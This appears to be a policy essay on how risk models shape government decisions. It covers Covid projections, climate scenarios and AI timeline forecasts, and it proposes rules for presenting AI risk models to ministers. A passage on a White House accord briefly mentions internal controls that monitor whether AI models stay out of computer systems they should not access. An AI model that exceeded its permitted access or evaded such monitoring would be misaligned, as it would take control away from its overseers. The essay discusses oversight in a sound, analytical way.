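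| Compute thresholds | Officials and legislators | The same people | Which companies have extra duties | The text of the laws | In 2023, 10^26 was more than any known model had used | Anthropic disclosed its own figures |
| Probabilities of catastrophe | Survey researchers, forecasters and SaferAI | Mostly nobody in government | Whether to restrict or ban advanced AI | Sanders quoted Hinton's figure | What counts as a catastrophe, and by when | Researchers varied the wording of the question |

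Only the compute thresholds certainly changed what a law requires, and in that case officials did the modelling themselves. For the other cases, most of the evidence is of conceptual or symbolic use. People who dislike a policy often claim that a model had more influence than this. *How Good is the Science That Informs Government Policy?*, which was written to question the quality of the Imperial model, calls it "vastly influential" on Britain's response to Covid-19. Critics who want to blame a model and modellers who want credit for it both gain by exaggerating its influence.

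Scholars as well as journalists omit the conditions attached to projections. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* lists Imperial's among the models that "wildly exaggerated" daily deaths. That is a fair description of Report 9 only if one compares its projection for a world where nobody acted with the deaths in one where nearly everybody did. Its projections for the policy Britain followed were too low.

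Outsiders were able to find most of the errors because the modellers had released something to check, such as a draft report or a program. The compute thresholds were also public from the start, but the facts needed to check whether they still worked were in the companies' records.

### Does an earlier date worry people more?

Modellers and their critics both tend to assume that alarming forecasts change minds, an assumption researchers have tested mostly on the public. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment on 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and the fourth read no forecast.

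Reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but the earlier dates generally did not make them more worried about losing jobs than the later ones. The forecasts did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

The study was large enough to rule out a big effect but not a small one. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and two groups of that size must differ by nearly six percentage points on a yes-or-no question before chance is an unlikely explanation. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) notes that Menon and Zhang also did not test whether people believed the forecasts. Anyone who found the 2026 forecast absurd had no reason to change their mind about retraining.

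A larger experiment did change opinion with an argument instead of a date. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictional politician's statement that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, with a promise to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

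Every statement that Battiston and colleagues tested, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. When invited to sign a real petition, about 43% of people said they would, and about 3% did. Most experiments on forecasts measure only what people say, so they may greatly overstate what people would do.

The two studies suggest that the public reacts more to the predicted outcome, and to what a politician promises to do about it, than to the predicted date. The dispute over whether *AI 2027* meant 2027 or 2030 probably mattered more to specialists and officials than to voters. But both experiments were about jobs, and people might respond differently to a forecast of mass death.

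### Uncertainty and reversals

The British government's autumn curve of 4,000 deaths a day raised the separate question of what happens to trust when a frightening projection turns out wrong. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. They varied who commented on Covid-19 models, whether the comment was critical, and how much uncertainty the message expressed.

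Messages that stressed the most alarming projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mainly among people with less scientific knowledge, according to Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). However, Kreps and Kriner found that later reversals in the projections could weaken this gain or even reduce trust in science. Dolan's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (2020) makes the stronger claim that reversals were associated with lower trust.

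Kreps told Cornell that leaders could acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in science, but according to the paper's abstract, emphasising it can erode trust in some contexts. Both can be true if plainly admitting that models simplify the world does less harm than dwelling on their flaws. The effect of criticism also depended on who made it. When people read a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaging the models, support for using them fell by 13%. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, apparently because people expected it.

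An adviser who wants action this month therefore has a reason to leave out the uncertainty, and if the projection fails, scientists in general may lose credibility. The incentive is strongest for someone who expects to publish one projection and weakest for someone who must present new figures every week. The experiments took place during a fierce partisan argument about the virus, so the percentages may not apply to other subjects.

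In July 2020, Wegwarth, Wagner and colleagues showed 2,011 adults in Germany four versions of the same Covid-19 information and asked which they would most like the government and health experts to use. Respondents tended to prefer the more candid versions (*Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, 2020).

| Version | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| States the uncertainty in words and numbers | 32% |
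| Denies that there is any uncertainty | 25% |
| States the uncertainty in words only | 22% |
| Doesn't mention uncertainty | 21% |

No single version had a majority, and a quarter of respondents wanted the experts to sound certain. Wegwarth and colleagues conclude that a majority preferred open communication, but this is true only if one adds the first and third rows, which gives 54%. The fullest version did best among people who thought the government's restrictions exaggerated, 39% of whom said it would most encourage them to comply, compared with 34% of those who thought the restrictions appropriate.

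The German and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the German participants compared four texts side by side and said which they liked, while the Americans reacted to a message without seeing the alternatives. People may prefer an honest range when offered the choice and still find a confident warning more persuasive when it is all they hear. Openness about modelling also had support in Britain, where 92% of an online panel in *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling* thought governments were responsible for making sure the public knew how modelling informed policy.

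### Security officials and percentages

Some intelligence agencies avoid percentages because they fear that a number makes a guess look scientific. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about odds of extinction. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, mostly military officers around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public.

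In one scenario, special forces propose a raid to free three hostages. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that, if so, the soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Participants then rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, on a scale from one to seven.

The numbers made people more cautious. In a group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. The result was weaker in the other group of 208, who read three scenarios. Numbers reduced their support for the same version of the raid, but the difference across all three scenarios was close to zero. Numbers also clearly reduced support among the public.

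Friedman and colleagues don't know why. One possibility is that numbers let readers combine the probabilities of successive steps. Multiplying 65% by 80% gives a 52% chance of rescuing the hostages, which is little better than a coin toss, whereas "likely" and "very likely" together still sound encouraging. Another is that officials dislike basing a decision on a subjective percentage. Only the first explanation would be a good reason to give ministers numbers.

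When the officials had to estimate probabilities themselves, they did worse with numbers than with words. They answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who used percentages gave answers 26 points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for those who chose from seven phrases, and their accuracy scores were 14% worse. The difference came mainly from the weakest forecasters and was not significant among the better half. Brief training may reduce the problem. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

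Agencies that prefer to express uncertainty in words can choose clearer ones. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that a vocabulary based on how readers interpret each term conveyed uncertainty more clearly than the official vocabularies of the IPCC and of American and British intelligence. Clearer words would not have helped with RCP8.5, though, because the IPCC gave no probability for its emissions.

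### Negotiators at the Paris conference

The closest test of how senior officials respond to a model took place at COP21, the 2015 climate conference in Paris. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues recruited 217 policymakers there for *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their countries' delegations. For comparison, they ran the same experiment on 140 business students who had trained for a simulated negotiation.

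Each person first estimated the chances that the world would warm by less than 2 °C, 2 to 3 °C, 3 to 4 °C or more than 4 °C by 2100. Only 18% of the policymakers gave four numbers that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest. Participants then saw what climate models projected for one emissions pathway based on countries' pledges, and gave their probabilities again for that pathway.

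About a fifth of the policymakers adopted the models' figures almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% did not change their answers. On average, the policymakers' new answers stayed closer to their own first guesses than to the models' figures. The students started from similar beliefs but moved further towards the models. Negotiators moved less than the other policymakers at the conference, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their countries' positions.

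Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone who isn't a climate scientist should have reported the models' figures. They also suggest a less damning explanation, that the question asked what would happen if emissions followed the pathway, but some policymakers may have given their own expectations, which included doubts that countries would keep their pledges. If so, these experts on climate policy treated a projection as a forecast, as newspaper readers do.

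Some participants saw a graph with only the average and the range that covered 90% of the models' estimates, while others also saw a dot for every model. In three of the four temperature bands, policymakers who saw the dots moved closer to the scientific figures than those who did not. The dots made no difference to the students, which is a reason to be cautious about applying experiments on the public to ministers.

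### Legislators and AI

Researchers have also run experiments on legislators. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature he met about 75 legislators to brief them on real bills and see how information changed their positions. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some gave expert information, and the control version described the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that either worked better.

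That finding fits the success of *AI 2027* in getting attention, but attention does not necessarily lead to votes. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can also backfire when used to build state legislators' support for childcare policies.

Officials' opinions on AI have moved quickly without any experiment. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in each of 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and a product they could try themselves may have persuaded officials more than any forecast would have. The surveys can't separate its effect from that of other events that year. Just over half of the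 officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

None of these studies followed a minister who saw a forecast, discussed it with advisers and then had to decide. A minister has colleagues to persuade and a position to defend, and hears competing claims for weeks. The Paris results suggest that such people cling to their views more than students do, and the security officials were more careful with numbers than sceptics feared. Neither result is much of a guide to how ministers would treat a figure like a 10% chance of extinction, on which forecasters disagree by a factor of a hundred.

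### Invited and uninvited models

Governments get different things from models they commission than from models they didn't ask for. Imperial's modellers had a seat on the committee that advised ministers, so they didn't need a public campaign. But ministers' interests shaped the questions, and in December 2021 the advisers left out the scenario in which Omicron was mild.

Uninvited modellers can choose their own questions, but they must compete for attention. The publisher of *The Limits to Growth* hired a public relations firm, and the *AI 2027* team had a popular blogger rewrite its drafts. The uninvited models that reach ministers are therefore mostly those that spread well, and a near date or a vivid story helps a model spread whether or not it is accurate. FutureSearch's later date for the superhuman coder, for example, got little attention.

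The climate scenarios fall between the two. Scientists designed them, but for a panel whose members are governments, several of which had said they wanted a pathway with very low emissions.

### How soon anyone can check

Critics could check the British government's autumn curve within weeks, but the standard run of *The Limits to Growth* still can't be distinguished from some of its rivals after fifty years.

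A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an official trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and the other gives 0.01%. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, the official should lower her confidence in the first forecaster from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.9999) ≈ 49.8%

She has learned almost nothing. Now suppose she trusts the AI Futures Model and a rival equally. The AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November 2026 as much as METR's estimate implied. If the rival had given 40%, and METR was right, her confidence in the AI Futures Model should fall to

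0.04 / (0.04 + 0.40) ≈ 9%

The AI Futures Project could be proved wrong quickly because it gave a probability for something that somebody would soon measure. One measurement, less than three months after the forecast, would settle most of the question. The climate scenarios can't be scored this way because they don't include probabilities.

### Rivals

A rival model is most useful when it starts from different assumptions, as the Sussex team's version of World3 did. Gould and Bostock's estimates don't count as a rival because they come from the AI Futures Model. A version of that model by ronbodkin changes an important assumption, but it forecasts when AI will outdo experts. Nobody has published a comparable rival model of the delay that a 60-day wait would cause.

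Officials may not welcome rival estimates, since two conflicting numbers can reopen a dispute, as they did over the Kings River dam. In the Paris experiment, however, policymakers gave the science more weight when they saw the separate estimates of all the climate models, each shown as a dot. Those models broadly agreed, whereas forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from near zero to 20% or more. Officials shown all those estimates on a chart might treat the disagreement as a reason to keep whatever view they already held.

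### Numbers that become law

Forecasters can change their numbers when the evidence changes, as SAGE and the AI Futures Project both did, but a number in a statute stays the same until legislators act. Of all the numbers in the seven cases, the 10^26 threshold had the weakest published justification and has had the firmest legal effect. Amodei's waiting period could be the next number written into law. A wait of 60 or 90 days would rest on a judgement about how fast AI is improving itself, which forecasters had to revise in less than three months in the autumn of 2026. His proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait, whereas California's law does not let an agency change its threshold.

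## Rules for presenting AI risk models to governments

Scientists and officials have been writing codes of practice for policy models for more than twenty years, and most of what those codes require would suit AI risk models too. AI laws, which are newer, make companies assess the risks of their own products but give little guidance on how to present a model to a minister.

### Auditing a model like a tax return

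In 2002 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that outsiders should be able to obtain the models behind regulations and see how the results change with different assumptions. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and Silvio Funtowicz, a philosopher of science, approved of this guidance in *When All Models Are Wrong* (2014), but admitted that opponents of a regulation could use such checks as a pretext for delay.

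Saltelli and Funtowicz proposed seven rules for what they called "sensitivity auditing". The audit takes place after the modellers have finished, when somebody wants to use the model for policy. The auditor asks who owns the model and what they stand to gain, looks for unstated assumptions, and checks whether the modellers have understated or exaggerated the uncertainty to suit a policy they prefer. The modellers should have tested their most sensitive assumptions before publishing, and other people should be able to understand and reproduce the results.

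The auditor also asks whether the modellers answered the right question. In a case described by Stuart Lane of Durham University and colleagues, modellers had spent years calculating river flows and the costs of flood defences without considering whether to store water upstream. One reason was that their software filled in every hollow in the landscape so that water always ran downhill. The option came up only when local people joined the work.

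The last rule forbids sensitivity tests that change one input at a time. Suppose a model has ten uncertain inputs, and put each on a scale from −1 to 1, with the modeller's best guess at 0. Changing a single input never takes the model further than a distance of 1 from its starting point. With two inputs, the circle of radius 1 covers 79% of the square of possible combinations. With ten, the equivalent ball fills

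π^5 / (5! × 2^10) ≈ 0.25%

of them. A modeller who reports that no single change made much difference has therefore explored almost none of the possibilities.

In June 2020 Saltelli and 21 co-authors published *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* in *Nature*. They asked modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, match the model to its purpose, consider the harm a number can do, and admit what they don't know. Their example of complexity was the model the US Department of Energy used to judge whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but one crucial input, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

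They also criticised Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths for implying a precision it didn't have. If anything, they understated the problem, because the range they cited in response came from varying only the reproduction number.

The manifesto relies on social norms, and a modeller who ignores it faces no penalty. In an interview published by the Open University of Catalonia (UOC, 2020), Saltelli said he had expected more criticism than he got, because many modellers are committed to building bigger models. Modellers may have found the manifesto easier to welcome because nobody would make them follow it.

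### Codes that governments have adopted

The British government wrote its code, the Aqua Book, after a failed rail competition cost taxpayers about £50 million. In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to run trains on the West Coast main line. Virgin Trains, which had lost the contract, went to court. In October the department cancelled the competition because officials had mishandled inflation and passenger numbers when calculating how much money bidders must guarantee. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior civil servant, then reviewed the models that departments relied on, and the Treasury published the code in 2015.

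The Aqua Book divides responsibility for an analysis among three people. A commissioner asks for it and explains its purpose, an analyst carries it out, and an assurer confirms that somebody has checked it properly. The more a decision depends on the analysis, the more checking it needs. This process suits errors like the one over the trains, which a second person would probably have caught. It doesn't suit models that nobody in government commissioned, such as *AI 2027* and the estimates of delay, because nobody had the job of checking them.

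The IPCC defines the probability words its authors use. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence exists and how well it agrees. Unless they note otherwise, they use the probability words only for findings they hold with high confidence. Under that convention, a statement that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would need a label such as "low confidence", because estimates vary so widely. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is usually quoted without such a label.

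President Trump's executive order of May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", has more legal force than any of these codes. It requires federal agencies to use science that others can reproduce, to be open about error and uncertainty, and to publish the data and models behind influential findings where the law allows. It also discourages them from relying on highly unlikely scenarios and cites their use of RCP8.5 as an example of this.

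On paper, much of this matches what Saltelli and Funtowicz wanted, but the order puts a senior official chosen by the head of each agency in charge of handling alleged violations. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter objecting that this would let political appointees decide which findings met the standard and punish the researchers behind those that didn't. Their objection is strong because every scientific finding has some uncertainty, so an appointee who dislikes a finding can always say that the researchers disclosed too little. The fairness of a rule about models depends on who applies it, and this order gives that job to people with a political interest in the result.

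### What AI companies must do

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to model each "systemic risk" from their most advanced models and to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They may express the estimate as a number, a score or a description. They compare it with risk tiers they have defined themselves, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it is obeying the EU's AI Act.

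Companies must also forecast when their models will reach a higher tier of risk. One company's framework, on the website of METR (2025), commits it to making these estimates. European regulators therefore now receive AI timelines from companies, which raise the same difficulties of mode, median and definition as *AI 2027*. The law allows some flexibility in reading the code. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* quotes the instruction to interpret commitments by their purpose because AI is developing so fast.

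California's SB 53 requires large developers above its compute threshold to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Internal use matters because companies often have a model for weeks before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it. The paper also notes that New York's law and the EU code cover internal use.

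Dario Amodei wants federal law to go further and require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Outside testers would examine the model, and evaluators working inside the company would check its safety practices. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a procedure designed to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports most of this but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable, given the present state of risk assessment. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they have complied with the law, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That would discourage companies from treating risk assessment as a formality.

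In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on AI that President Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December the White House published deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027 (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended, for example by staying out of computer systems they should not access. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

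| Rule | What the company produces | Who receives it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A model of each systemic risk, with an estimate of likelihood and severity | The AI Office | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its own assessments of catastrophic risk | The public, and the state for internal use | Law |
| Amodei's proposal | An assessment before training or internal use | The government and outside evaluators | Proposal |
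| White House accord | Standards for monitoring and controlling models | The company's board, with an auditor it hires | Voluntary |

Only the EU code has much to do with modelling, and it lets the companies choose the method. None of these rules covers a model of what a law would achieve, such as the delay estimates, or a model built by a campaign group, a university or a think tank. The eight rules below would apply to anyone who presents an AI risk model to a decision-maker, including the decision-maker's own staff.

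### Purpose and conditions

A modeller should begin by stating what the model is for. Saltelli and colleagues cite GENESIS, a model of shoreline erosion. The US Army Corps of Engineers used it to justify spending on beaches, although the cost–benefit calculation couldn't realistically predict how waves would erode them. *AI 2027* had a milder form of the problem, because it was meant as a prediction but many people used it as an argument for urgency.

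Stating a model's purpose takes one sentence. The best objection is that modellers can't control how their model is used, and a politician who wants a forecast will treat it as one whatever its stated purpose. But a stated purpose at least lets a careful official notice when a colleague is using the model for something else. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which its authors labelled a recommendation, shows that a scenario can state its purpose and still work as a story.

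Keeping a result's conditions attached to it would have prevented more trouble than any other rule. "510,000 deaths" and "business as usual" both caused harm once people repeated them without their conditions. The drawback is that conditional sentences are longer and less frightening. Critics could fairly add that the rule has already failed, since Ferguson and colleagues stated their condition in the same sentence as the number, and journalists dropped it.

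The modellers were right to state the condition, but they left others to summarise the report. Someone will always reduce a report to one line, so the modeller should write that line herself and include the condition. She could also put the condition in the figure's name. "The no-action projection" is harder to mistake for a forecast than "the projection", and RCP8.5 would have caused less confusion if its designers had called it "no policy, five times the coal".

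### The distribution and the inputs behind it

If *AI 2027* had shown the whole distribution, readers would have seen that 2027 was the most likely year but that its authors expected a longer wait. Showing the distribution also guards against false precision. Saltelli and Funtowicz illustrate this fault with a joke about a museum guard who says that a fossil is 60 million and nine years old, because it was 60 million years old when he started the job nine years ago. Gould and Bostock's estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days has a similar fault. If the true figure could be three times larger or smaller, it could be anywhere from 42 to 378 days, so the last digit of 126 is meaningless.

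Few ministers will study a graph of a probability distribution with a long tail. A more serious problem is that a distribution made from guesses is also a guess, and drawing it as a smooth curve can make it look like a measurement. To address both problems, a modeller should give the median, a range, and the probability of whatever result would change the decision. For example, a minister who thinks a waiting period is worthwhile only if it gains at least three months needs to know the probability that it gains less.

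Modellers should also show which inputs most affect their results. Two months after *AI 2027* was published, titotal showed readers how much its timing model depended on the assumption that each doubling would take less time than the last. According to Saltelli and Funtowicz, the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, added its sensitivity analysis only after Nordhaus had attacked its discount rate. By then people were asking why the team had chosen that rate, and the damage to the review's credibility went beyond the rate itself.

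Following this rule can take a lot of work. A proper test varies all the uncertain inputs together, which for a program as large as CovidSim requires a specialist team and a supercomputer. Even then, modellers can vary only the inputs they have thought of. Saltelli and Funtowicz call this "lamp-posting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. When ronbodkin changed the structure of the AI Futures Model, the forecast date moved by twenty months, which varying the original inputs would not have revealed. So the rule should require a short list of the inputs and structural choices that matter most, with the evidence for each. For a simple model, one person can produce this list in an afternoon.

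### Rivals and records

The one rule governments should not impose on people who bring them models is that they seek a second, independent one. The rule addresses a real problem, because Lifland's figures and Gould and Bostock's seem to confirm each other although they come from the same program. But few people can build a rival to the AI Futures Model, and the modeller who publishes first is the least suited to build one. A strict rule would also have kept the Sussex team from presenting its findings, since it found World3's weakness by rerunning that same model.

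If a decision is expensive or hard to reverse, the government should pay somebody to build a second model with different assumptions, and if it hasn't, the briefing should say so. Even a crude second model is much better than none. Häggström's calculation, for example, multiplies the length of the wait by six generations of models, and any official can check it. Saltelli and Funtowicz think simple models are generally better for policy, since people can see how the assumptions produce the result. The best objection is that rival modellers can share data and habits, so their models can agree for bad reasons, as the climate models did about carbon removal. Officials therefore need to ask what the two models have in common before they are reassured by agreement.

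Publishing each version of its forecast and scoring past ones would have spared the AI Futures Project a good deal of trouble. When Kokotajlo defended the group to a sceptical reader on its blog, he gave his own original median as 2028 and Lifland's, from memory, as "2030 or 2032". A history the group published later put Lifland's at 2031. The reader suggested a front-page tracker of how the forecast had moved as new data came in, which was a good idea because even the lead author was unsure of the old numbers.

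Scoring is simple when a forecast has a probability and a date. The Brier score, a common method, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance, of which seven happen, averages 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

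Scoring forecasts makes honest forecasters look worse than rivals who never publish anything that could be wrong. A more fundamental problem is that the forecasts governments care about most, such as the odds of extinction, will never produce a useful score. Governments should therefore require each model to include some forecasts for the next year as well. These can't prove the model's long-range claims, but if they turn out wrong, those claims deserve less trust.

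### Interests and judgement

Disclosing interests takes almost no effort. Saltelli and Funtowicz give the 2008 financial crisis as an example of what happens without disclosure, because the banks that sold risky mortgages also used the models that made them look safe. Disclosure for an AI model should cover who paid for it, who employs the modellers, and which policies they support. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, discloses at the top of the article that she runs a firm that sells assessments of AI systems. She argues that the White House accord needs a proper definition of an independent auditor, including rules about conflicts of interest. Readers can allow for her business interest and still see that she's right that an auditor who helped design a company's controls shouldn't judge them.

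Disclosing a modeller's interests can give people an excuse to ignore her model. Nearly everyone who understands advanced AI works for a company that builds it, campaigns about it or hopes for a grant to study it, so an official who discounted every interested party would have nobody left to consult. Officials could fairly ignore a modeller's interests if outsiders could check everything she did, but outsiders rarely can, so officials need to know which way an error would be likely to lean.

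The eighth rule is to mark judgement as judgement, including the answers of simulated experts. Saltelli and Funtowicz recommend a notation called NUSAP, which the Netherlands' environmental assessment agency has adopted in its guidance. It attaches five things to a number. Applied to Gould and Bostock's estimate, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | About 4 |
| Unit | Months of delay to superintelligence |
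| Spread | Wide; possibly under a month or nearly a year |
| Assessment | Low confidence, because it depends on how much AI speeds up research |
| Pedigree | A simulation whose inputs are partly measurements and partly the modellers' intuitive guesses |

The last row is where a modeller would have to write "five characters played by one language model", if that was the source. This makes the model look weaker, sometimes weaker than a competitor with unmarked guesses. Choosing which data to fit is also a judgement, so the line between data and guesswork is blurred, but an official still gains a lot from knowing whether a parameter came from 153 people in a laboratory or from a conversation in an office. The late note about intuition in *AI 2027*'s forecast would have been more useful on the first day.

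### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a minister must decide whether to support a waiting period, and an adviser sends her the sentence "A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by four months." It has no condition, range or source, and it presents the output of a simulation as a fact about the law. Following the eight rules, the adviser might write this instead:

> This estimate is meant to help the minister decide whether to have a waiting period and how long it should be. It does not forecast when superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost every mental task, will arrive. If every leading AI company had to wait 60 days before using a new AI model in its research, and all of them obeyed, superintelligence would arrive about four months later. That is the middle of a wide range. The delay would be close to zero if AI does little to speed up research, while a rough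 calculation that assumes research stops during each wait gives about a year. The result depends most on how much each new AI model speeds up research. There are few measurements of this, and one published in November was far above what the modellers had expected. Much of the rest of the model is based on their judgement. Two teams have published similar figures, but they used the same model, and nobody has built a comparable rival. The group that built the model campaigns for a pause in AI research, and the companies that know most about the subject would have to obey the rule. The figures date from December 2026 and will need revising if Anthropic reports what it learned from its 14-day waits.

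Applying Häggström's method to a longer wait gives the figure of about a year, since six generations of 60 days take 360 days. Before the paragraph goes to the minister, the adviser should also ask the modellers for the range, because "wide" could mean two to eight months or zero to two years.

The new version is more than twenty times as long as the old one, and a busy minister may read only the third sentence, which at least begins with its condition. For the press office, the adviser could write a short version that also puts the condition first, so that a headline writer would have to cut it deliberately: "If companies obey, a 60-day wait would probably delay superintelligence by a few months, though the figure is very uncertain."

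A minister who reads only the short sentence is likely to consider whether four months is enough. The longer version would probably prompt two better questions: how the government would know whether companies were obeying, and how much new models speed up research today. She could work on both before the law was passed. She would also have to ask what companies would do with the extra months, which she can't learn from the model.

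### The case against strict rules

Opponents of regulation have often demanded more certainty to prevent action, and these rules would give them more to demand. A company that disliked a waiting period could ask for another sensitivity analysis, then a second model, then a new score. Delay matters more here than in most fields. In the autumn of 2026 the AI Futures Project had to revise its model after less than three months, so a six-month review would end after the version it assessed had been replaced.

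The rules should therefore require disclosure without giving anyone the power to stop a model from reaching a minister. Anthropic's experience with its own risk reports offers some support. It publishes them every three to six months, with outside review required only in some circumstances, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, thinks it helps that a report can't block a release whatever it contains, because its writers then have less reason to soften it. That argument is convenient for a company, and a report that can't block a release is a weaker safeguard. But the argument applies well to a model presented to a minister, which is meant to inform a decision that somebody else will take.

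Strict rules would also favour people with money. Anthropic or Google could pay for a global sensitivity analysis and a professional audit, while titotal did their work in spare time. Desai similarly warns that audits too expensive for small developers would leave gaps in the market. Requirements could rise with the stakes, as they do in the Aqua Book. In a few sentences, anyone can state a model's purpose and the conditions its results depend on, disclose their interests and admit which parts are guesses. A sensitivity analysis and a rival model should be compulsory only when a large decision depends on the result, and should then be publicly funded. Critics of a model should not have to meet the same standards as the people who present it, because they need to show only that something is wrong.

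Another danger is that officials will fill in the form and stop thinking. Amodei makes a similar argument about AI legislation in general, explaining that Anthropic held back from proposing detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 partly because rules written before the risks were clear might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Porter's history suggests that timing isn't the only problem. Officials like fixed procedures because a procedure lets them decide without seeming to, and a completed checklist could serve that purpose as well as a number does. Saltelli and colleagues want experts to be willing to tell politicians that "there is no number-answer to your question", as the American epidemiologist Anthony Fauci once did, and any set of rules should allow that answer.

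The strongest reason for having rules despite these drawbacks is that a government has to make assumptions even if it doesn't use a model. Suppose the minister rejects the waiting period because the evidence is too weak. She has then assumed that AI isn't speeding up research enough for a wait to matter, that a few months' delay would do more harm than good, or that other countries would use the time to catch up. Each of these assumptions is as uncertain as anything in the AI Futures Model, but without a model nobody has to write it down. If her officials recommend doing nothing, they should have to write the same paragraph for that choice, with its conditions, range and guesses.
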